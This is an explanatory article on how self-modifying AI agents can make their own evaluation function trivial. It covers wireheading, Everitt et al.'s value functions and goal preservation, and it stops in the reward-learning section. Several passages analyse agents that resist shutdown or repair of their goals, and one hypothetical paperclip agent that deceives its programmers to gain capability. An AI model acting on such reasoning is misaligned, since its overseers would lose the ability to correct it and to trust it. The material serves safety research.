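# Evaluator trivialisation: how a self-revising agent can empty its own judgement of outcomes

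## What it means for an evaluation to become vacuous

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses its actions by their expected results. Its evaluator is the part that scores or ranks those results. Theorists most often model the evaluator as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each course of events. Some agents can also change themselves. For example, a program with write access to its own source code can alter the lines that compute its scores. Evaluator trivialisation occurs when an agent that once ranked some outcomes above others revises itself so that it ranks no reachable outcome above another. The agent goes on acting, but its evaluator no longer favours any action over the alternatives.

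"Evaluator trivialisation" is a descriptive name, and the closest established term is "hedonistic self-modification". *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses that term for an agent that rewrites its utility function so that every situation scores highly. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, also speak of "trivial" rewards and "degenerate solutions" when a scoring function is constant.

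### The parts of a formal agent

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in notation that much of the field shares. At each step, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which may be a line of text, a camera image or a reward signal. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the action. Its utility function, u, takes a history and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its policy is the rule that selects an action for every possible history.

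The utility function scores one moment at a time, so the agent needs a further rule, the value function, to add up expected future utility when it compares actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. If h is the history, a the action and e the percept that follows, the value of taking a is

Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(hae) ]

where E is the average under the agent's belief and V(hae) is the value of carrying on with the policy from the longer history hae. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q. If several actions share the highest Q, the formalism leaves the choice among them open: ties break arbitrarily.

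Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. Each percept contains the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility function returns that reward. Because of a bug in the interface, if the agent submits a certain command in place of a move, its utility function becomes "return 1". From then on, a won game, a lost game and an illegal move all score 1.

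### Why every policy is optimal under a constant utility function

Research on reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture, gives a precise definition of a trivial evaluation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected total reward. It also defines a "trivial simplification" as the change from a reward function that ranks some policies above others to one that ranks them all equally. Evaluator trivialisation is a trivial simplification that the agent itself brings about.

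Whether an evaluation is trivial depends on the set of policies it is applied to. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a household robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose it earns one point for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other rooms. While the attic is open, policies that clean it score higher than policies that don't. If someone locks the attic, every remaining policy earns zero, so the evaluation becomes trivial even though the reward function hasn't changed.

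Suppose that at each step an agent can press a left button, which turns on a lamp for that step, or a right button, which does nothing. Its utility function returns 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Always pressing left is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and always pressing right is worth 0, so the agent presses left. Now suppose its utility function changes to return 0.3 whatever happens. Always pressing left, always pressing right and any mixture of the two are then all worth 3.

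In general, if u returns the same number c on every history, the discounted total along any infinite history is c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). The average of a constant is that constant, whatever probabilities the belief assigns. Every policy therefore has the value c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. The agent's behaviour then depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule. An agent that takes the first action on its list may press left forever, while one that draws at random presses each button about half the time.

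This fact has long caused problems in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that an all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, including the one the researcher has observed. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modify the learning problem to rule out constant rewards as explanations of an expert's behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that no number of experiments can exclude a constant reward, and that an agent with a constant reward may happen to behave exactly like an agent with a purpose. Behaviour alone therefore cannot prove whether an evaluation has become trivial. For example, a chess program whose evaluation had become constant would look unchanged from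 outside if its tie-breaking routine happened to favour its old moves.

Some changes to a utility function look drastic but don't make it vacuous. Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the set of optimal policies the same in every environment of the kind they study. The constant is reward the agent receives whatever it does, and the multiplier only changes the units, like converting dollars to cents. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then dividing by 3 gives the equivalent rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking of the states, and only multiplying by zero removes it, because every state then has the same reward.

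The results on constants and shifts assume that the agent's actions cannot change how many steps it gets to score. If they can, even a constant score distinguishes between actions. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, compare two slot machines: one should never quit a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0 dollars. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove the corresponding theorem for an idealised agent that knows its environment. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more percepts, and show that it is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. The agent avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and it has something to gain by living, but seeks death if rewards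 are negative.

*DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, tests this point with a task in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Although the reward is constant in both versions, the agent should keep moving between the two states when it is +1 and end the episode when it is −1. If the end of the episode counts as zero, then zero is the only constant reward that is trivial without qualification.

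### Four degenerate forms

An evaluation can fail to rank outcomes because every outcome gets the same score, every outcome gets the maximum score, no outcome gets a score, or the outcomes are incomparable. Each case affects choice differently.

The proof above covers the case where all actions have equal scores. The comparison works as designed and returns every action, and the tie-breaking rule picks one.

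A scoring function that always returns the maximum, such as "return 1", is a special case of one that scores every outcome equally. An agent that can choose its own future scoring function, and that cares about the scores it will then receive, can do no better than the maximum, so it might choose this function on purpose. Because the constant is 1 rather than 0, the agent's total also depends on how long it runs. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, running forever is worth 10 and shutting down after one step is worth 1. Everitt and colleagues describe two possible results: a "survival agent" that cares only about continuing to exist, and a more benign agent that does not care whether anyone shuts it down. Only the second agent's evaluation is completely trivial, because the survival agent still prefers to keep running, although it no longer distinguishes between ways of playing chess.

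A score is undefined when the sum in the value function does not converge. Alexander and Hutter give the example of an environment that alternates between rewards of +1 and −1 whatever the agent does. Without discounting, the running total alternates forever, so no agent has a defined expected total in that environment. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, finds the same failure in a much more general setting. His agent gives some probability to every computable environment, and its utility function has no upper or lower limit. Expected utility is then the sum over environments of utility times probability. De Blanc constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow so fast that infinitely many terms of this sum are at least 1, so it cannot converge to a finite number. A corresponding argument applies to negative utilities, and together the two arguments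 show that the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

In de Blanc's case, the utility function still scores one complete course of events above another, but the agent can't rank the policies it must choose among. The policies aren't tied, because they have no defined expected utilities to compare. A real program would do whatever its comparison routine does with a missing value. De Blanc says the simplest cure may be a bounded utility function. The earlier paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, with beliefs of this kind, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The agents of Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem because their utilities lie between 0 and 1 and they discount the future. An agent that could install any scoring function would not have this protection.

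An evaluator cannot represent incomparable outcomes by giving each one a single number. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Philosophers distinguish incommensurability from a tie with the small-improvement test, in which one option is made slightly better. If the two options had been equal, the agent would now prefer the improved one. If it still has no preference, they were incommensurable. A single utility function cannot represent this state, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Wang therefore argues that agents built as optimisers cannot identify it.

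An agent with incomparable options can still act. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) reports the economist Amartya Sen's proposal to choose an option that is not known to be worse than any other. This rule removes inferior options when the agent ranks some pairs of outcomes, but when it ranks none, the rule removes nothing and the choice is as arbitrary as under a constant utility function. The small-improvement test does not help here, because it needs a reachable outcome that the agent ranks above another. An agent that ranks nothing would look the same as one that is indifferent between all outcomes, judging by conduct alone. This fits the difficulty of separating indifference from incomplete preference, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954 and *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions.

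### Changing the criterion that judges changes

An evaluation can be trivial without any revision by the agent, as when an engineer writes "return 1" into a program by mistake. A reflective agent, by contrast, can make its own evaluation trivial, because it represents its own workings and can use that representation to change them. In Everitt and colleagues' model of utility modification, each action combines something done in the world with a choice of the utility function for the next step, so keeping the current function is one choice among many.

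Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers a vocabulary for what such a choice alters. He separates the rules by which a system operates, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria that select or judge the changes. In machine learning, a network's weights are rules, the optimiser that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the loss function, which measures error, can serve as a criterion. He then distinguishes four regimes by the deepest thing that changes:

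- In the fixed regime the system acts and its organisation stays as it was. An automaton running an unchanging table of instructions is an example.
- In the local regime a low-level rule changes, as when training adjusts weights under a constant loss function.
- In the structural regime the system changes a control rule or the mechanism of change itself. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial, belongs here.
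- In the evaluative regime the system changes the criterion.

Evaluator trivialisation belongs to the evaluative regime. In Koch's scheme, the depth of a change is independent of self-knowledge. He calls a change at any level reflexive if an internal representation helps to cause it, and blind if none does. An agent could thus empty its criterion deliberately, by editing a function it represents as its own, or blindly, through a process with no model of what it is altering. Koch also insists that anyone who claims self-modification must specify where the system ends. A language model whose developers retrain it with a new reward function has not modified itself, although one might say that a larger system containing both the model and the training process has. He lists no uncontroversial example of the evaluative regime among present artificial systems.

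The evaluative regime has its own difficulty, which Koch calls the evaluative lock. To select a change determinately, a system needs a criterion that stays fixed during the selection. If the change is to the criterion itself and the old criterion approves its successor, the revision relies on the authority of the standard it discards. If a third criterion approves the change, one must say what that criterion is and how it relates to the old one, and the same question then arises about any change to the third.

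Koch does not discuss constant criteria, but the lock affects them unevenly. An agent with a discriminating criterion can use it to reject a trivial successor. For example, an agent that judges by games won would find "return 1" a poor replacement for a function that rewards winning. But if the old criterion, or whatever stood in for it, allows the change, the agent then scores all outcomes equally and has no reason to restore the old function or to leave it off.

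Koch suggests one way around the lock, available to software in particular, which is to copy the system, try the revision on the copy in isolation, and judge the result from the original's standpoint. For the chess agent, this works if the original function does the scoring. The copy would play no better than its tie-breaking rule allowed, and the original function would give it a lower score, whereas the copy's own scores would all be 1.

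## Theorems on when an agent would choose a constant evaluation

An agent will reject replacing its evaluation function with "return 1" if it tests the change on a copy of itself and scores the copy with the original function. Two early writers on AI safety argued that a capable agent doesn't need the copy, because it can reach the same conclusion by thinking ahead. Later work turned their argument into theorems, which also show which agents would accept the change.

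### The argument that agents preserve their goals

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) answers an objection to building AI systems that benefit people. The objection is that whatever piece of code registers success will become the system's real goal, and a capable system will therefore make that code register success all the time. Yudkowsky calls this wireheading, meaning a short circuit in the agent's own goal system. The word comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains stopped eating and kept pressing a lever.

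One of his replies is that the objection leads to a regress, because an agent that confuses its goal with a counter of successes could equally confuse the counter with its belief about the counter, and so on. His main reply is that an agent chooses between imagined futures by checking how far each one fulfils the goals it has now, rather than the goals it would have by then. In a future where a broken goal system registers enormous success, the agent's present goals go unmet, so it treats the short circuit as a flaw to avoid.

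To explain why this is not circular, Yudkowsky separates the content of a goal from its representation, meaning the data in memory that encode it. A chess program whose goal is to win games can protect the memory that encodes this goal because damage to that memory would lead to fewer wins. The reasoning would be circular if it were used to justify the goal itself, as when someone cares about hamburgers only because he would otherwise own fewer hamburgers.

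*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) extends the argument to AI systems in general. It argues that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. The changed agent would work against its original goal from then on. Since a change of utility function affects everything an agent does afterwards, Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves closely before they modify anything.

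*AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's thesis. It finds strong support for the claim that an AI design could end up with these drives, but argues that further assumptions are needed to show that it very likely would. The theorems below identify some of those assumptions for the drive to preserve goals.

### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) gives a mathematical version of the argument. He wanted agents to compute utility from a learned model of the world, so that they would gain nothing by deceiving their own senses. An agent could escape this design by replacing its utility function, so he needed to show that it would not choose to.

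In his framework, a policy returns two things for every history h: an action a, and the policy π′ that will choose the next action. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha)

where v(π′, ha) is an average over the observations that may follow the action. The same utility function u appears at every step, however often the agent replaces its policy. The optimal agent, π*, always picks the pair of action and successor with the highest value. If several pairs tie and one of them keeps π* in charge, it picks a pair that keeps π*.

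Hibbard proves in Proposition 4 that this agent never modifies itself, assuming that the discount factor γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some history a successor π′ were strictly better than π*. Then, after the same action, π′ would have to do better than π* from at least one observation. From there, π′ could do better only by picking a better pair of action and successor, but π* already picks the best available pair at every history.

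The result covers changes to the utility function and to the discount factor, since both would show up as changes of policy. Hibbard (2015) restates it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adding the condition that the agent has enough computing resources to calculate these values. He defends the tie rule by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement, but the rule matters more than this defence suggests.

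### The model of utility modification

Everitt and colleagues tried to find where the goal-preservation argument fails. In their model, whenever the agent acts in the world, for example by making a chess move, it can also install any available utility function. This deliberately gives the agent more control over its goals than real agents have. If an agent with unlimited access to its own goals leaves them alone, an agent with less access has fewer opportunities to do harm.

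They also define a parallel model in which the agent chooses its next policy directly. The two models are largely equivalent because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that returns 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent can therefore make any change to its future behaviour by changing its future utility function.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by applying its initial utility function, u₁, to what actually happens, including the effects of any modifications. An agent whose current utility function always returns 1 can therefore perform very badly.

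What the agent will do depends on its value function. Let m be the world action, e the percept that follows, u the current utility function and u′ the function that the agent installs along with m. The three value functions are:

- **Hedonistic:** Q = E[ u′(hme) + γ · V ], where V scores each later step with the utility function that the agent will have after that step's action.
- **Ignorant:** Q = E[ u(hme) + γ · V ], where V scores every later step with u and assumes that the current policy will go on choosing the actions.
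- **Realistic:** Q = E[ u(hme) + γ · V ], where V scores every later step with u but assumes that the policy resulting from u′ will choose the actions.

Everitt and colleagues argue that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build a hedonistic or an ignorant agent. A design in which actions affect only the outside world naturally produces an ignorant agent. But an agent whose world model accurately represents self-modification can still use a value function that ignores it.

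### A worked example

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the chess agent's current function scores good play at 0.5 a step. If the agent installs "return 1", its later moves will depend on its tie-breaking rule, and the current function would score this arbitrary play at only 0.1 a step. The agent is about to make a good move and must decide whether to install "return 1" at the same time. If it keeps its current function, all three value functions give 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

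A hedonistic agent scores the change with the new function. Every step is then worth 1, for a total of 10. Since 10 is more than 5, it changes itself.

An ignorant agent scores the future with its current function and expects its current policy to continue. It therefore predicts that it will play well and score 0.5 a step whether or not it makes the change. Both options total 5, so its tie-breaking rule decides between them.

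A realistic agent also uses its current function, but it foresees that its play will be arbitrary after the change. Its good move now is worth 0.5. The later steps are worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in total, or 0.9 after discounting by one step. The change is therefore worth 1.4, and the agent refuses it.

| Agent | Function that scores later steps | Policy it expects to act later | Keep current function | Install "return 1" | Choice |
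|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current | 5 | 10 | Changes |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 5 | 1.4 | Refuses |

Only the realistic agent correctly predicts how well it would perform after the change. Measured by the initial function, the hedonistic agent will also achieve 1.4, although it expects 10.

In the same example, a realistic agent would accept the change only if the changed agent would play just as well as before. If play after the change were worth x a step by the current function, the change would be worth 0.5 + 9x, which reaches 5 only when x is 0.5.

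Now suppose that the agent could instead halve its scores by installing u/2. The same moves would still be best. A realistic agent would again expect 5 and would not mind the change, because it judges results by its present function. A hedonistic agent would expect 2.5 and reject the change, because it cares about the size of its scores.

### The three theorems

Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. Utilities cannot exceed 1, so no policy can have a hedonistic value above 1/(1 − γ). A policy that installs "return 1" at every step reaches this value whatever world actions it takes, so it is optimal from any history. The value function in the theorem does not account for how modifications affect later actions, but Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that takes this into account. Anticipating these effects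 is therefore not enough to protect an agent that scores the future with its future utility function.

The theorem shows that a constant function is among the hedonistic agent's best choices, but other functions can tie with it. Suppose the agent plans to follow a strategy and installs a function that returns 1 for moves in that strategy and 0 for all others. The agent will also expect 1 at every step, even though this function still ranks some moves above others. In the formal model, the choice between this function and "return 1" is arbitrary. In practice, the constant has the advantage that it is very easy to write and still returns 1 if the agent makes an unplanned move by mistake.

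Theorem 15 concerns ignorant agents, which predict that their present policy will choose all later actions. It compares two policies that differ only in the self-modification they make at one step. The agent's utility function and beliefs take no account of modifications, so the sums that define the two policies' values match term by term, and the policies have equal value. An ignorant agent may install a constant function, or damage its own circuits, because it expects neither change to reduce value. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would consider the dent when evaluating the collision, but not the bad driving that the damaged computer would cause.

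Theorem 16 concerns realistic agents whose initial policy, π₁, is optimal under the realistic value function. Such an agent may replace its policy any number of times, and each replacement may choose the next. The theorem states that, whatever percepts arrive, every action the agent takes will be as good by the initial utility function as the action π₁ would have given.

The proof is by induction. The first policy acts optimally by assumption. If the policy in charge at some later step also acts optimally, it won't install a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so installing that successor would have strictly lower expected value than handing control back to π₁. The next policy therefore acts optimally too.

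Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, because the realistic value function is expected performance as measured by the initial utility function. The theorem extends this guarantee to the whole chain of successors.

### How far Theorem 16 goes

Hibbard's agent also uses a realistic value function, but his proposition shows only that one optimal policy, the one that breaks ties in favour of staying the same, does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that a statement of this kind also holds for ignorant agents. In the worked example, the ignorant agent values changing and staying the same equally, at 5, so only a rule against changing without a strict improvement would keep it safe. Theorem 16 rules out harmful changes under every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, because a realistic agent values a harmful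 change less than staying the same (1.4 against 5 in the example).

The theorem protects only the agent's behaviour, which leaves a small gap. Suppose the chess agent's tie-breaking rule happened to favour the moves it makes now. It would then keep playing well under "return 1", and a realistic agent that foresaw this would value the change at 5, the same as no change. It could therefore install a constant function without violating the theorem. The resulting agent would play well but be fragile, since nothing in its evaluation would favour good play if someone later altered the tie-breaking rule.

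The guarantee also holds only on-policy, meaning in situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A successor may act badly in situations that the agent would never enter. For example, a chess agent that never plays a certain opening could install a successor that plays it terribly. This does no harm as long as the agent chooses its own openings, but the guarantee doesn't cover games where an operator forces that opening on it.

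Another assumption is that utilities and beliefs are modification-independent, meaning that the utility function scores only what happens in the world and the next percept doesn't depend on what the agent has done to itself. Everitt and colleagues regard the condition on beliefs as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. They present the condition on utilities as an advantage, because designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty might block useful changes, such as faster code that produces the same behaviour.

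Finally, the theorem applies whether or not the initial utility function is a good one. A realistic agent that refuses "return 1" will also resist its designers when they try to correct a mistake in u₁. If it is supposed to learn its values by changing its utility function, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also drop any routine that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. The learning problem has a partial remedy. Hibbard observes that if an agent weighs several candidate utility functions by their probability given the evidence so far, the weighted sum is itself a single utility function that never changes. The agent can then learn which candidate is right without any change it would have reason to resist.

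### Whether the changed agent cares about survival

Everitt and colleagues do not determine when installing "return 1" produces a survival agent and when it produces an agent indifferent to shutdown. They consider the survival agent the worst case, and note that even computer viruses, which are very simple survival agents, can be hard to stop.

We can't tell from the model whether an agent that uses "return 1" would avoid shutdown, because every history in the model continues forever and every step gets the same score. To find out, we have to add a rule for scoring the steps after shutdown. If those steps still score 1, the agent's total is 10 whether it shuts down or keeps running, so it is indifferent. If they score 0, shutdown lowers its total. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% chance of shutdown before each new step, the agent's expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95),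 or about 6.9. An action that reduced the chance to 1% would raise the total to about 9.2.

Such an agent may keep playing chess much as it did before, because it has a reason to win if its operators switch off programs that lose. Its evaluation becomes trivial only in situations where its actions can't affect how long it runs.

In the chess example, the agent's only remaining task after the change is to make sure that nobody restores the old utility function. The formal model doesn't cover such repairs, because it includes only changes that the agent makes itself. Whether an agent would resist repair depends on its value function, which the command "return 1" leaves in place. Suppose that engineers restore the old utility function after one step and lock it. A hedonistic agent would expect 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 with the repair and 10 without it, so it would try to prevent the repair. An ignorant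 agent that had installed "return 1" by accident would score every future with that function. It would expect 10 either way and have no reason to resist, provided that the repair did not shorten its run. An accidental constant should therefore be easier to undo than one that the agent installed to get higher scores.

### When the current function recommends a change

A realistic agent rejects "return 1" because its present utility function gives the result a low score, but it would accept a change of utility function if its present one scored that change highly. Omohundro describes three such cases, all of which arise because an agent stores its utility function in the physical world.

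One example is an agent whose utility is the total time its stored function has the value zero. Its best plan is to overwrite that function with one that always returns zero. This would be deliberate evaluator trivialisation, chosen using a function that did discriminate between outcomes. Omohundro calls such a utility function very obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build it.

If the utility function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might also delete the parts that it expects never to need. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely too. An agent that did this and then met a situation it had ruled out might have no score for any of the possible outcomes.

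Omohundro finds a case involving conflict with other agents more interesting, and he credits it to Carl Shulman. An agent can change its utility function so that it values retribution even when retaliating harms the agent itself, and then show the new function to its rivals. They then have reason to believe that it will retaliate, so they leave it alone. The agent has reason to make the change because it expects to do better, as judged by its old function, once its threat is credible.

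Blackmail offers a similar motive. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a step when nobody threatens it but only 0.3 a step when it pays a blackmailer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted totals are 5 and 3. The agent could give itself an enormous penalty for ever giving in, and let potential blackmailers verify the change. If they then don't threaten it, the agent gets 5 by its old function.

A change made for such a reason can persist after the reason is gone. For example, an agent might want only paperclips, while its programmers will let it become more capable only if it is harmless to people. The best option for its goal would be to keep its utility function and deceive them. If they could detect the deception, its next best option might be to adopt a harmless function that still left room for some paperclips. Years later it might be powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips,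 but it would no longer want to because it would still have the harmless function.

These cases don't contradict the theorems, because each one breaks an assumption. The agent that wants a stored zero has a utility function that depends on its own modifications. The agent that saves memory has limited resources, which the theorems leave out. In the retribution and blackmail cases, other agents can inspect the utility function and react to it, so what happens next depends on the modification. Hibbard excludes this by assuming that the environment cannot read the agent's program.

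Most changes of this kind would not produce a trivial evaluation. An agent that cared about nothing would be immune to blackmail, since no threat could make any outcome worse for it. But in the worked example, the arbitrary play that follows "return 1" leaves the agent with 1.4, less than the 3 it would keep by paying. A specific penalty for giving in would leave it with 5. A constant evaluation would be the best defence only if the blackmailer would otherwise leave the agent with less than 1.4 and no more selective commitment was available.

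### What the agent has to know

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, does not accept that capable agents will protect their utility functions, and holds that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving optimisers. Theorem 16 answers this objection for one class of agents, those that optimise the realistic value function exactly and know what each modification will do. It does not show that engineers can build such an agent, or that a program which rewrites itself piece by piece will meet these conditions as it does so. Everitt and colleagues would next like to relax the second condition, so that the agent has to learn what its modifications do.

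Yudkowsky proposed a stopgap for immature systems. Any action that refers directly to the goal system counts as possibly problematic, and a system that can't predict the consequences of such an action should not take it. The ban loosens as the system gets better at prediction. It works only for changes that the system can recognise as affecting its goals, and the difficult changes may be those that seem unrelated to them.

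A last variation on the chess example shows how much this matters. Suppose a realistic agent finds an update that it believes has a 99% chance of improving its search, which would raise its play from 0.5 to 0.6 a step, and a 1% chance of overwriting its utility function with "return 1". Good play from the next step onwards would be worth 6, and arbitrary play would be worth 1. The update is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1), or about 5.86. This is more than the 5 the agent would get without the update, so it installs it. The agent has made no mistake by its own standards, but one time in a hundred it ends up with a constant evaluation.

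## Ways an evaluation can become empty without the agent choosing it

The chess agent with the risky update loses its evaluation because new code overwrites its utility function. An agent's evaluation can also become empty while the utility function's code stays the same. The agent may replace the model of the world that the function refers to, or learn its goal through a process that its own actions can steer. It may widen its beliefs until its expected utilities are undefined, or adopt a rule of reasoning that lets it prove anything. Each of these changes can begin as an ordinary attempt to learn more or reason better.

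### A new model of the world

Many goals concern things in the agent's model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this model the agent's ontology, and says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its goal may not be well defined. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. A program in this position might return an error for every possible future, or it might find no moving atoms and give every future the same score.

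De Blanc's remedy is to translate the old utilities into the new model. For each new state s′, the agent works out how likely it is that s′ corresponds to each old state s. It then takes a weighted average:

U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U_old(s)

Here φ(s | s′) is the probability that new state s′ corresponds to old state s, and the sum runs over all the old states. If there are two old states, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, then a new state that corresponds to the good one with probability 0.8 is worth 0.8.

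If the agent has no idea how the two models correspond, it might give each old state a probability of one half. Every new state is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the evaluation is trivial. The agent reached this result by applying a reasonable averaging rule to an uninformative translation, not by deciding that nothing matters.

A translation has to be exactly flat to have this effect. If one new state is worth 0.51 and another 0.49, the agent will make the same choices as if they were worth 1 and 0, because multiplying every score by 0.02 and adding 0.49 doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. But when a translation is nearly flat, small errors in the agent's estimates or rounding in its arithmetic could easily outweigh a difference of 0.02.

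De Blanc's method is meant to find informative translations, and he doesn't discuss flat ones. It looks for a φ and a second map in the opposite direction that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. With a good pair of maps, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the answer back with little error. The maps should also preserve what the agent expects to observe. De Blanc measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and searches for the maps that minimise their total.

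He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten searches from random starting points, the method matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It also matched the new middle location to each of the two old middle locations with a probability of about one half. The right end is still worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0, so the goal survives. A uniform translation would have made all five locations worth 0.25.

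The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the end. Suppose instead that an agent wants a lamp in a sealed room to be lit. One button switches the lamp between lit and dark, another does nothing, and the agent sees the same thing whether the lamp is lit or dark. Its new model also has two states, p and q, which behave in the same way. The new model reproduces all the old predictions whether p or q is matched to "lit". De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels, so his method cannot determine which match to use.

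A search that stopped at the first perfect match would therefore have an even chance of reversing the agent's goal. An agent that averaged the two matches would value both states at 0.5. The agent could avoid both results by remembering that the lamp was lit before the change of models and working out which new state the lamp is in now, but the method doesn't use such evidence.

Percepts stay the same when the model changes, so defining utility over them would avoid the problem. De Blanc rejects this because designers usually care about the world, and an agent that cares only about its percepts may manipulate them. He suggests that programmers could instead specify a utility function for one model they understand and have it translated to all the others before they switch the agent on. He describes his own method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too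 much computation for large ones.

A goal's meaning can also change gradually. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) calls this representation drift. For example, a person might start protecting cows after deciding that they are pets. An agent told to make people happy might begin with conventional methods, then conclude as its understanding grows that forcing heroin on them would work better.

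These are cases of reinterpretation, and the agent still prefers some outcomes to others. Drift would empty a goal only if the concept came to cover everything or nothing. Suppose an agent wants as many as possible of 100 people to be happy, and its concept of happiness widens until all 100 count as happy whatever the agent does. None of its actions can then improve the total. If even one person's happiness still depended on what the agent did, the agent would have something to aim for.

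Herd and colleagues argue that people are partly protected from representation drift because they come to value the means to their goals as ends in themselves. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons will often go on helping them after losing their faith. Similarly, an agent that valued many related concepts would keep most of its values if one of those concepts lost its meaning. But an agent that can acquire values by association can also acquire bad ones, and it may come to value a simulation as much as the real thing. An agent with fixed goals avoids this but is more exposed to representation drift.

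### A goal that the agent can steer

Designers who can't write down a goal precisely may have the agent learn it from people. This creates a problem if the agent is already trying to score well on the goal it will eventually learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They describe the learning process, ρ, as a rule that takes everything that happened in an episode and gives a probability to each possible reward function. If h is the complete history, the value of a policy π is

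V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where the first sum is over histories and the second is over reward functions. The agent scores each history with the reward function that the same history leads it to learn. It can therefore raise its score by doing well at a given goal, or by arranging to learn an easier one.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment settles which reward function is right, and the agent's actions only give it evidence about the answer. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives a probability to each reward function in each possible environment μ, such that

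P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum is over environments. A process is riggable if the agent can change the reward function that it should expect to learn, averaged over everything that might happen, by choosing a different policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The learning rule stays the same, but its status depends on what the child believes about the parents.

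| What the child believes | Status | What asking a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Reveals a fact that was already settled |
| The parents' answers are independent, and either answer is equally likely from each | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the result, but not its odds |
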